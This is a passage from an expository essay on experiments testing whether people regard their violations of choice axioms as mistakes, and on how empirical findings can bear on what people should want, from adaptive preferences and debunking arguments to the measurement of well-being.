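The second and third methods did badly on closer examination. People often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because they hardly minded which option they got, neither of which means they thought they had chosen badly. In the third method, some people had not realised that the arithmetic task involved no risk, and the patterns were much weaker among those who had.

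The first method was more trustworthy but missed many mistakes. In the arithmetic task, where the researchers could identify every wrong answer, about a quarter of the people who answered incorrectly had filled in the table correctly. Researchers can also look for choices that break axioms, as Nielsen and Rehbeck do, but the 2026 experiments did not evaluate that method.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show that a person has the wrong objectives. Suppose a critic says that people who buy a lot of sugary drinks care too little about their health. The critic might show that these people don't know the risks, or don't think about them when they buy. But if they know all the consequences and still think the drinks are worth it, facts about the consequences won't prove them wrong.

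The researchers think wrongly discarding a sound choice is worse than missing a bad one, partly because classical liberals demand strong proof before anyone overrules a free choice. Someone who cared more about protecting people from their own errors might accept a less reliable test if it caught more of those errors.

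## Experiments that let people reconsider their choices

Another way to find out whether a choice was a mistake is to show it to the person who made it and ask her. Economists have mostly tried this with choice axioms, because they can show someone that two of her choices break an axiom without taking a view on what she should want. If she then changes one of the choices, she seems to have judged for herself that it was a mistake.

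The idea goes back to a dispute in the early 1950s between the French economist Maurice Allais and the American statistician Leonard Savage. It concerned pairs of choices like these:

- $10 for certain, or an 80% chance of $13.50
- a 25% chance of $10, or a 20% chance of $13.50

Many people choose the certain $10 from the first pair and the 20% chance from the second. But the second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so the certain $10 becomes a 25% chance of $10 and the 80% chance becomes a 20% chance. The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires anyone who prefers the certain $10 in the first pair to prefer the 25% chance of $10 in the second.

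Savage defended the axiom by arguing that the added 75% is the same whichever option you take, so it gives you no reason to switch. Allais thought certainty could matter in its own right, and that it disappears when both options become risky. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was arguing about "the rational man" and not "the real man". Savage had himself made choices that violated the axiom, but on reflection he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

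In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon talked participants through the axioms they had broken and let them change their choices. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this early work suggested that people wanted to correct failures of transitivity. But people may change their answers to please the expert they are talking to, which psychologists call a demand effect. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people prepared arguments for and against what they had chosen, and most of those who had broken the independence axiom kept breaking it. The study had only 29 participants, though, and the choices were imaginary.

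The economists Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated this test to modern standards. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that Humphrey and Kruse got much the same result: people often stuck with a choice after reading an argument against it. So Savage's change of mind doesn't seem typical for this axiom.

### Rules and their opposites

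The best-known modern experiment produced results more favourable to the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Participants each saw 18 rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles paying up to $30. They could let each rule determine their choices or make the choices themselves. For example, if they accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would give them A rather than C without asking. Any one of their decisions could determine their pay, so they had a reason to accept only rules they trusted.

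Six of the rules were axioms and six were their opposites, which the researchers called control axioms. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, picks C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. The other six were meaningless. Someone who accepted any official-looking rule, or wanted to save effort, would have accepted the opposites too, but people accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10%.

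Next, everyone made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had picked many of these choices because earlier participants had broken axioms on them. Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. They broke axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and axioms they had declined 24% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the last stage, each person saw every conflict between her choices and a rule she had accepted, with an explanation of what the rule required. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Of 468 conflicts with the axioms, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. When they removed a conflict, they sided with the axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposites of the axioms.

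Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. But the 36% shows that some people will change a perfectly good choice to fit an absurd rule. The evidence that people endorse the axioms is therefore the gap between 79% and 36%, and the 47% alone would prove little.

The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some people were probably tired. In a version where choosing for yourself cost $1, the share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 33% at people's first opportunity with each axiom to 65% at their last. Others may have thought that a rule can be right in general and still have exceptions.

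The researchers then tested the independence axiom alone on 500 people online. Three quarters accepted it and only a quarter accepted its opposite. But when people broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite.

These participants also took a test made up of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Below-average scorers who had broken the axiom changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Above-average scorers who had broken it changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. Stanovich had earlier argued that the answers abler people give are evidence of which answers are right. By that argument, these results would give the independence axiom no support.

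### Smaller steps

People may fail to correct violations of independence because the axiom is hard to take in. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to avoid this problem by breaking it into six simpler principles. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make imaginary investments for retirement, where the outcome was the amount they could spend each year from the age of 65. One option, for instance, looked like this in two different frames:

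- A coin toss gives you either $150,000 a year or a second toss, between $108,000 and $52,000.
- You have a 50% chance of $150,000 a year, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000.

These descriptions give the same chances of the same incomes. One of the six principles is that a person who prefers this option to another under one description should also prefer it under the other description. When students broke a principle, they saw both of their choices on one screen and said whether it made sense for the choices to differ. If they thought the choices should match, they could pick which one to keep.

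Of the 596 students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. Between their first choices and the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies they committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the share of possible failures of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The exception was that students sometimes chose differently at a later stage if they had turned down a safe investment than if nobody had offered them one. They did this about 14% of the time both at the start and at the end, so some people may want to choose this way.

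The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were consistent. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for inconsistent pairs, so being asked to reconsider did not by itself make them change their answers. But students may have changed inconsistent choices because they wanted to look consistent. This check can't rule that out, because that wish would affect them only when the screen pointed out a conflict.

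When students changed a choice, about 46% of the time they said that they had made a mistake, and about 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principles. The second seems to be weaker support, because changing your mind isn't the same as admitting an error, as with Norma and her box of fruit.

If reconsidering had uncovered settled preferences, students should also have ended both sessions with much the same choices. Between the two sessions, 68% of their initial choices matched, and 72% of their final choices did. Some of the remaining difference arose because most students faced different sums the second time, but even among those who saw the same sums, only 78% of final choices matched. The students became much more consistent within each session but only a little more consistent between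 sessions.

### One axiom at a time

Nielsen and Rehbeck based their main conclusion on all six axioms together, but the table lists each axiom separately. The last two columns show how often people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it changed their choices to fit it.

| Axiom | What it requires | Accepted it | Changed choices to fit it | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
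| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you take A from A, B and C, take A from A and B | 83% | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | If you take A over B and B over C, take A over C | 83% | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | If you take A over B once, do so again | 85% | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of reaching any given sum | 90% | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |
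| Independence | If you take A over B, take a chance of A over the same chance of B | 83% | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Branch independence | If two gambles share a prize with the same probability, changing that prize in both should not change your choice | 82% | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these data, taking into account that each person gave several answers. They confirmed that people preferred every axiom to its opposite. But they found only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, for which people were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite.

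It would be wrong to conclude that people saw nothing to correct in the other four. People corrected violations of consistency more often than violations of any other axiom, but so few had accepted its opposite that there was little to compare them with. Dominance is more puzzling. In one question, Nielsen and Rehbeck offered these gambles:

- a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75
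- a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75

For any amount, the second gamble is at least as likely as the first to pay that much or more, and it is more likely to pay the top prize. Yet 59 people who had accepted the dominance rule chose the first gamble, perhaps because they compared the gambles line by line and noticed that $9 is more than $1.50. After the explanation, 20 of them switched, 11 dropped the rule and 27 changed nothing. It is hard to think of a good reason to prefer the first gamble, so the 27 probably didn't follow the explanation or didn't care enough to act on it, and neither would mean that they rejected the rule.

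Bayle and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not recognise a violation of dominance or either independence axiom, even when someone points it out, because these axioms involve mixtures of gambles, which people find hard to think about. But Bayle and colleagues also say that people who break the independence axiom seem to reject it. These explanations conflict, because someone who doesn't see that she has broken a rule hasn't rejected it. The Cornell results favour the first explanation, since students corrected most violations once the researchers had split the axiom into simple steps.

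To check one of the two positive findings, Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. 78% accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its opposite, which suggests that many had not understood the rules. On average, people who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite. By the same measure, the figures in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%. The effect was in the same direction in the new experiment, but most violations went uncorrected.

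### A reason to break the rules

None of this tells us whether anyone has a good reason to break an axiom. One candidate is regret. Herweg and colleagues offered people two gambles in which a random number from 1 to 100 decided what each would pay:

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. Gamble 1 also gives a 42% chance of €9, while Gamble 2 gives only a 38% chance. Gamble 1 is therefore better by the dominance rule, and it pays 36 cents more on average.

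Now suppose a woman knows that she will compare her prize with what the other gamble would have paid. If she takes Gamble 1 and the number is above 80, she gets nothing, while Gamble 2 would have paid her €30. If she takes Gamble 2, the most she can miss out on is €21, which happens when she gets €9 and Gamble 1 would have paid €30.

Whether this should change her choice depends on how her regret grows with the sum she misses. On average she misses €7.62 with Gamble 1 and €7.98 with Gamble 2, so if regret is proportional to the money, Gamble 1 is still better. But large misses may hurt out of proportion. If regret grows with the square of the sum, for example, her expected regret is:

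- Gamble 1: 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² ≈ 195
- Gamble 2: 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² ≈ 122

A person could see that Gamble 1 offers better chances and still choose the other gamble, giving up 36 cents on average, to avoid the worse regret. Graham Loomes and colleagues offered a version of this choice in 1992, and 42% of their 90 participants took the dominated gamble.

Some of those people may have overlooked the dominance. When Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people only a list of each gamble's prizes and their chances, nobody took a dominated gamble. The list makes the dominance easy to see, but it also leaves out which prize from one gamble goes with which prize from the other, so people can't tell what they might regret. The earlier choices could therefore have come from overlooking the dominance or from trying to avoid regret.

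An economist could also argue that the woman hasn't broken the rule. Getting nothing after missing €30 may be a worse outcome for her than simply getting nothing, and if the economist lists these as separate outcomes, Gamble 1 no longer dominates. This is Kolmar's problem of how to divide up the options. Someone has to decide whether regret counts as part of the outcome. If every feeling counts, no choice will break an axiom.

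### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues kept the three stages of the earlier design but made breaking an axiom look less foolish. They left out the opposites, called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and usually showed which prizes went together. In the last stage, people looked again at all their choices related to an axiom, including those that obeyed it.

In the main experiment, 237 people in Bonn accepted dominance 83% of the time, transitivity 68%, consistency 54% and branch independence 40%. The consistency figure isn't comparable with the 85% in Ohio, where consistency meant making the same choice again. In Bonn, it meant treating two gambles alike if they gave the same chances of the same prizes, even when different numbers won. Someone who wants to avoid regret has a reason to break the Bonn rule, because which numbers win affects what she might miss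 out on.

A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. Of the 948 pairs of a person and an axiom, 59% involved no violation and about 16% were unclear. In the remaining 25%, roughly 30% of violations were mistakes and 70% were intentional, so the often-quoted 70% covers less than a fifth of all pairs.

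Herweg and colleagues' results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's largely because the two studies counted different people's violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only if they had accepted an axiom and then broken it, which excluded everyone who had declined the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues also excluded those people, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. For transitivity, it fell from 73% to 43%. Showing which prizes went together mattered much less, since 83% of clear violations of transitivity were still intentional with the plain lists.

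Leaving out people who decline an axiom removes those most likely to reject it, but including them causes a different problem. Someone may decline a rule because she likes making her own choices or expects to follow the rule anyway. If she then breaks it, this counts as a mistake only if she changes something in the last stage. Otherwise it counts as intentional. About 70% of the intentional cases came from people who had declined the axiom at the start and never changed their minds. Some of them surely meant to break it, but others may simply have done nothing, like the worker who leaves her pension form blank. In the other 30% or so, people had first accepted the axiom and then dropped it, which is better evidence that they rejected it.

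Herweg and colleagues also suspect that placing the axioms among absurd rules made them look more attractive in Ohio. This is plausible, but they changed the wording and several other features too, so nobody knows how much the absurd rules mattered. If they are right, people's acceptance of rules depends on how researchers present them, as their choices between gambles do. An economist who hoped to settle conflicts between choices by asking people which rules they accept would then have to decide which presentation of the rules to trust.

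### What a change of mind can justify

Even if better experiments removed these problems and showed that nearly everyone, after careful reflection, wanted their preferences to be transitive, a prescription would still need a bridge premise that what people endorse after reflection has some authority over what they chose before.

Benjamin and colleagues openly assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would prefer if they deliberated fully and made no errors of reasoning, and that coming closer to those conditions gives a choice more authority. They acknowledge that the second assumption may be false. Removing one defect doesn't necessarily improve a choice if others remain. For example, a student who becomes consistent by switching to her worst choice in every frame has removed a conflict but may end up worse off.

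The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa offers a different premise, which makes rationality relative to the person. A choice that breaks an axiom is irrational for someone if she wants to change it once she understands the violation, but not if she is content to keep it. Experiments can then show who has been irrational, though the same pair of choices would be a mistake for Savage and reasonable for Allais. It would also be hard to criticise someone who kept her choices because she had misunderstood the explanation, unless the experimenter could tell misunderstanding from disagreement.

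Neither premise would justify telling everyone to obey an axiom when informed people disagree about it. An economist who wanted to justify that would need an argument that doesn't depend on people's agreement, such as the money pump argument, which has its own evaluative premise.

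## How findings about people can bear on what they should want

People often talk each other out of wanting things without first settling what makes a life good. Suppose a man wants a job in London because it pays £6,000 a year more after tax. His sister points out that his rent would go up by £9,000, and he loses interest. Her facts bear on whether he should want the job, though they don't entail that he should stay. Social scientists can produce many facts like these and use them to criticise or support people's wants in at least five ways. Each way needs a bridge premise, italicised in the arguments below, and some of these premises are much easier to accept than others.

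### Wants that rest on false beliefs

The sister's argument is roughly this:

- He wants the job only because he believes it would leave him with more money.
- It would leave him with £3,000 a year less.
- *If someone wants something only because of a false belief, his wanting it gives him no reason to pursue it.*
- So his wanting the job gives him no reason to take it.

The man probably accepts the premise. A desire-based theorist can accept it too, because the man's basic desire was for the money, which the job won't provide. If the extra rent had been only £2,000, the same kind of evidence would have supported his wanting the job.

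The main difficulty is establishing that the man wants the job in London only because of a mistaken belief, since he may also like theatres or want to live further from his sister. An economist could give him the figures and see whether he still wants the job, but lessons can change people's choices for bad reasons, as Bernheim and his colleagues found when they taught compound interest. The belief also has to be one that evidence can correct. If the man wants to live in London because he thinks life in the provinces is a waste, no figures about rent will show that he is wrong.

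### Dewey on what ends cost

The American philosopher John Dewey thought evidence about means and consequences could correct people's goals as well as their plans. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he distinguished prizing something, which means holding it dear and looking after it, from appraising it, which means judging it in light of what it takes to get and what follows from having it. People desire many things they have never appraised. Dewey thought a thing is desirable, not merely desired, if a person would still want it after appraising it.

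Dewey borrowed an example from a comic essay by Charles Lamb. Some villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like the taste so much that they build more houses, shut pigs in them and burn them down. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the value of an end didn't depend on the means of reaching it. The villagers' mistake may only be about means, since they could use an oven. But if burning houses really were the only way to roast a pig, they would have good reason to stop wanting roast pork.

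A less exotic version concerns a lawyer who wants to become a partner in her firm:

- Becoming a partner would take ten years of seventy-hour weeks, and she would see little of her children.
- She cares more about time with her children than about being a partner.
- *People have reason to give up an end if pursuing it would cost them more of what they care about than achieving it would bring.*
- So she has reason to give up trying to become a partner.

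Weber could have accepted nearly all of this, but Dewey went further and denied that she needed any ultimate standards beyond testing. In Dewey's view, a desire begins with something wrong or missing, and the end a person adopts is a proposed solution. The lawyer may want to be a partner because her colleagues ignore her opinions. A sociologist could interview partners to find out whether anyone listens to them. If nobody does, the promotion won't solve her problem, and she might do better to change firms.

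This goes further than the argument about costs, because it assumes that an end is good if it removes the trouble that prompted it without causing worse trouble. The assumption fits the lawyer better than the mountaineer, who may have had no trouble until she started climbing. Someone also has to judge which troubles are worse. Dewey thought people judge an end by other ends that they aren't questioning at the moment, and can question those later. This describes sensible deliberation fairly well, but people who start with very different ends might never agree. The lawyer could also stop minding that people ignore her, but whether that would solve her problem depends on what we think of people who stop wanting what they can't have.

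### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to describe adaptive preferences, which form when people unknowingly adjust their wants to what they can get. He contrasted this with deliberately training yourself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who equates welfare with satisfied preferences, because on that view the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes.

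The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said that they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Nussbaum described badly malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and did not seem to think anything was wrong until a government programme reached them. The argument in such cases is:

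- A woman is content with very little food because she has never been able to get more.
- *If deprivation caused someone's preference, the preference is poor evidence of what is good for her.*
- So her contentment is poor evidence that she has enough food.

A similar argument applies to manipulation. If a teenager wants cigarettes because a tobacco company has taught him to associate them with independence, his wanting them is poor evidence that they are good for him.

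The premise about deprivation is plausible for food, but perhaps only because we already know that people need food. Consider a man who hoped to be a concert pianist, found at fifteen that his hands were too small, and now loves teaching the piano. He also adjusted his wants to what he could get, but it would be odd to call his love of teaching defective. So we need a view about which losses matter. Nussbaum offers one in her list of ten central capabilities, which includes bodily health, play and control over one's surroundings. She thinks people should be able to have these things, though they may decline to use them, as someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. Many people would agree with most of the list, but it is a substantial theory of what is good for people, and surveys did not establish it.

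Some critics think the idea of adaptive preferences encourages outsiders to disrespect people's views. In 2002 the philosopher Uma Narayan discussed the Pirzada women of Old Delhi, who live in seclusion and veil themselves in public. They complain that the veil is uncomfortable and that they have had little schooling, but they also value the standing that seclusion gives their families. Narayan argues that they are bargaining with the options they have, and that someone who dismisses their choice as the product of oppression treats them as dupes. The philosopher Harriet Baber similarly argues that a person who picks the best of several bad options may still prefer a good one.

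Researchers can sometimes test this by widening the options. If the hungry woman takes more food as soon as someone offers it, her wants had not adapted. If she refuses it, the researchers have a reason to find out why, but her refusal doesn't by itself entitle them to overrule her. Using a preference's history only as a reason to ask again is more respectful, and it requires only the weaker premise that choices from a wider range of options are usually better evidence of what is good for people.

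The best experimental evidence for the fox's behaviour comes from a much milder setting. In *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, Pedersen (2020) reports that Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran six experiments with 1,304 people. Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes the main design. After a practice round of a cognitive test, the researchers randomly told people that they had scored in the top or bottom 20%. Participants then predicted how happy, grateful and proud they would feel if they scored in the top 10% on the real test. Those who thought they had done badly predicted less of all three feelings and said that the test had little to do with who they were. But when they received a top score, they were as happy as everyone else and much happier than they had predicted.

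The paper includes a preregistered replication in a large sample, with a design the researchers committed to in advance, though the same team ran it. *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* found something similar among 288 Americans before the presidential election between Bush and Gore. People who cared about the result judged a candidate's victory more desirable when the researchers made it seem more likely.

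It is less clear why people do this. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes, such as thinking well of yourself while knowing you failed at something important. In a standard test of dissonance theory, people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their opinion more than those who did not. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) reports that 39 laboratories tried this with 4,898 people and found no significant difference. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) explains that the replicators don't think they have disproved the theory. The essay task is also quite unlike the test of sour grapes.

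The people in Sjåstad's experiments wrongly predicted their own feelings, so we can criticise their lowered interest without mentioning how it arose. The same is true of the Bengal widows if they were wrong about their health, which a doctor could have checked. Adaptation becomes a separate problem only if people finally get what they had stopped wanting and don't enjoy it.

### Judgements with suspicious origins

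Another way to criticise a value is to argue that whatever produced it was unlikely to produce true beliefs about value. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. The best-known recent one concerns people's judgments about a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen. Most people think it is acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one man instead, but not to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it.

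In *Pushing moral buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested what makes the push seem worse. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one version of the footbridge story. In one version, which 72 people read, a man called Joe pushes the victim with a pole. In another, which 160 people read, Joe stands next to the victim and presses a switch that drops him through a trapdoor. People rated the push 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than the switch. Neither touching the victim nor standing close to him made a significant difference, so people seemed to be reacting to Joe's use of his own muscles.

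This finding has held up fairly well. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, collected data from 27,502 people in 45 countries. In the trolley version, the use of muscles lowered ratings by between 0.6 and 1.1 points on a nine-point scale in each of three groups of countries. Their main analysis left out 81% of the participants, many of whom already knew such dilemmas, but the result was much the same with everyone included. The evidence for a second finding from 2009, that muscles matter only when Joe harms the victim intentionally, was consistently strong only in Western countries. FORRT's *Pushing moral buttons*, an online record of replications, lists a further attempt from 2024 with mixed results.

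Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer had already used earlier findings of this kind to argue that we should not trust our reluctance to push. With the muscles put in, the argument becomes:

- People think it is worse for Joe to push the man partly because Joe would use his own muscles.
- *Whether a killer uses his own muscles makes no moral difference, and judgements that depend on irrelevant factors deserve less trust.*
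- So the judgement that it is worse for Joe to push the man deserves less trust.

Greene and Singer drew the much broader conclusion that people should distrust deontological judgements in general but keep trusting consequentialist ones. Deontological judgements forbid some acts even when those acts would do more good, while consequentialist judgements favour whatever has the best results. Greene and Singer also relied on brain scans that Greene and other colleagues published from 2001 onwards, which suggested that emotion drives deontological judgements and reasoning drives consequentialist ones.

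Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that the argument's force comes entirely from its evaluative premise. Greene and Singer both admit that this premise rests on moral intuition and not on experiments. Once we accept it, we can delete every mention of emotion from the argument without weakening it. Without the premise, the scans show only that a judgement is emotional, and many philosophers think emotions help people to see what matters. Berker adds that a deontologist could use the same form of argument against Singer, by saying that consequentialist judgements ignore something relevant, such as the fact that benefits to five people don't compensate the one who dies.

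Berker also found problems with the evidence. In the 2001 study, people who approved of "personal" harms like pushing took 6.8 seconds to answer, compared with 5.0 seconds for those who disapproved, as if they first had to overcome an emotion. But some of the cases were hardly dilemmas. In one, the question was whether to push your unpleasant boss off a building, and nearly everyone quickly said no. When Greene and colleagues later left out such cases, they found no reliable difference in response times.

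Berker seems right about the brain scans. But the experiments with poles and trapdoors are useful, because a person who thinks muscular force is morally irrelevant may not know that her own judgement depends on it. That argument needs only a modest evaluative premise, and Berker agrees that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with his bare hands or from a distance. The broader conclusion does not follow from this argument. People also disapprove of lying and breaking promises, which involve no muscular force, and some may have disliked the push because they doubted it would work. Greene and colleagues asked about this doubt and adjusted for it, though Berker still thinks it may explain part of the difference. According to Königs (2018), Greene has since modified the argument several times and worked hard to show that the science matters.

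Debunking arguments that appeal to evolution are even harder to limit to the values they target. Schwartz and Bardi suggested that people everywhere rank concern for their own circle above concern for outsiders because this ranking helps groups to survive. If that explanation discredits the ranking and implies that outsiders matter just as much, the same reasoning would seem to discredit people's love for their children and their wish to stay alive, which evolution has presumably also shaped.

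Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, accepts that the problem is general and uses it against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, so a realist has to say how this influence relates to the truth about value:

1. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed people's values about as the wind pushes a boat with nobody steering. The boat might drift to Bermuda, but it would be an amazing coincidence.
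2. If there is a relation, it is presumably that our ancestors survived because they could recognise what was valuable. But biologists have a simpler explanation. Creatures that felt moved to protect their young left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to protect them.

One objection is that people have been reflecting on their values for thousands of years and could have corrected them. Street answers that people can criticise a value only by relying on other values, which have the same history, so reflection would be like cleaning something with "contaminated tools".

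Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, including those they would have after reflection. If so, a value's evolutionary origin doesn't by itself discredit it, whereas if realism is true, such origins threaten nearly all values at once. Either way, evolution gives us no reason to reject loyalty to our own circle while keeping concern for strangers. Singer tries to avoid this conclusion by saying that consequentialist intuitions don't seem to be products of evolution, which Berker finds hard to believe. Street's argument may also apply to more than values. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. If we accepted that, we could hardly go on treating the evidence for evolution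 as a reason to believe in it regardless of our attitudes.

### Values nobody could live by

The philosopher Owen Flanagan proposed in 1991 that a moral ideal should be psychologically possible for creatures like us. Psychologists could then count against a value by showing that people can't live by it:

- No parent could care as much about every other child in the world as about her own.
- *It is not true that people should want what they are unable to want.*
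- So it is not true that parents should care equally about every child.

Evidence of real impossibility is rare, though. The Israeli kibbutzim, for example, raised children communally, partly to weaken the hold of the family. Children slept in a children's house and spent only a few hours a day with their parents. By the end of the 1990s, practically every kibbutz had moved them back to their parents' homes. The arrangement had lasted for decades, so its end doesn't prove that people can't live that way. It is better evidence that parents disliked the arrangement, which counts against it.

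The philosopher David Estlund raises a different problem with the example of a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to do otherwise. Even if he can't bring himself to stop, we still think he has a duty to. Similarly, a worker who can't make herself care about her life at seventy may still have reason to care. The bridge premise is safest when it concerns what people couldn't do however hard they tried. It also allows for ideals that people can approach but never reach, so a parent who can't love every child equally might still have reason to care more about strangers than she does now.

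### When a policy changes what people want

Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a wild valley to make a boating lake. Whichever it chooses, children will grow up walking in the valley or sailing on the lake, and will be glad of the decision. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the thing being assessed, and *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) discusses the problems they cause for judging large interventions.

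Economists often avoid the question by taking preferences as given. Norton (1994), in *Economists' Preferences and the Preferences of Economists*, distinguishes two reasons for this. George Stigler and Gary Becker treated people's basic tastes as fixed, which leaves little about them to study. Others leave the study of how preferences form to psychologists and sociologists. Norton thinks the second position is easier to defend and wants economists to work with those disciplines. He points out that environmentalists value wild places partly because experiencing them shapes what a society cares about. A survey of what people would pay for the valley today can't measure that influence.

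A government could judge a policy by people's present preferences, but that rule would have kept girls out of school wherever families saw no use in educating them. If it judged a policy by the preferences people have after it takes effect, it would have to approve any policy that made people like it, including successful propaganda. A cautious government might act only when the old and new preferences agree, but in the case of the valley they don't.

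Elster suggested a way to tell which changes of preference deserve respect. Suppose a man who prefers the country moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. If he moves back and soon prefers the country again, he probably just likes whatever he is used to. If he still prefers the city, he may have learned something about it. Social scientists could run this test by following people who move. But someone who tries heroin may also go on wanting it, so a lasting preference is not always an informed one. The test also can't be run on the people who grew up with the lake, because nobody can give them the valley back, although researchers could look for people elsewhere who have lived with both.

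The arguments from false beliefs and from costs are the safest of the five because the grounds for criticising one of a person's wants are other wants that she keeps. The man still wants money and the lawyer still cares about her children, so each can accept the criticism without adopting anyone else's values. The argument from impossibility is nearly as safe when the impossibility is real, but it can only rule values out. Arguments from deprivation or suspicious origins depend on a view about which losses matter or which influences are irrelevant. That view may be uncontroversial for hunger or muscles, but people dispute it for seclusion or for loyalty to one's own circle. When a policy reshapes people's wants, even the argument from costs is weaker, because the wants used to measure the cost may change too. The government can still correct false beliefs about how many jobs the lake would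 bring, but to choose between the walkers and the sailors it needs a premise about whose preferences should count.

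## The science of well-being as a test case

A government that can't decide between the walkers' preferences and the sailors' might instead ask which policy would make people's lives go better. Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring how well people's lives go, and some governments now track the results. These researchers publish findings about what is good for people, so they must have some idea of what that is.

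### Feelings, judgements and lists

One way to measure well-being is to record how people feel from moment to moment. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, in *Back to Bentham?* (1997), called this experienced utility, to distinguish it from the economist's utility, which only represents a ranking. Let u(t) be how good or bad a person feels at time t, where zero is neutral. Her total for a period from 0 to T is then

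∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt,

which adds up her feelings over time. This requires a scale on which an hour at 2 is as good as two hours at 1.

The rule follows from three assumptions. Adding a neutral stretch to a period doesn't change how good the period is, feeling better at some moment never makes the period worse, and replacing one part of the period with a better part makes the whole better. Together these imply that order doesn't matter, so a life that goes from misery to joy is no better than one that goes from joy to misery. Many people would disagree, and recording more feelings would not show they were wrong.

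Researchers record feelings as they happen because people can later judge an experience differently from how it felt. In 1993 Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial and 90 seconds in another, with the water warming slightly over the last 30. The longer trial involved more pain in total, but most people chose it when they had to repeat one of the two.

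A second approach is to ask people for an overall judgement, usually with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" and a scale from 0 to 10. Plant notes in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that answering takes 30 seconds or less, whereas reconstructing the feelings of a single day takes about 40 minutes. A third approach uses a list of goods. Some psychologists ask people about their relationships, competence and sense of meaning, while development economists prefer facts about people's circumstances, such as life expectancy and schooling.

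### The painter and the accountant

Plant discusses an artist who is poor and miserable but firmly believes that painting is a better life for her than accountancy. Suppose, using invented figures, that she tries each for five years, is awake for 16 hours a day, and judges both lives by the same standards.

| | Painter | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a day at +2 | 4 | 10 |
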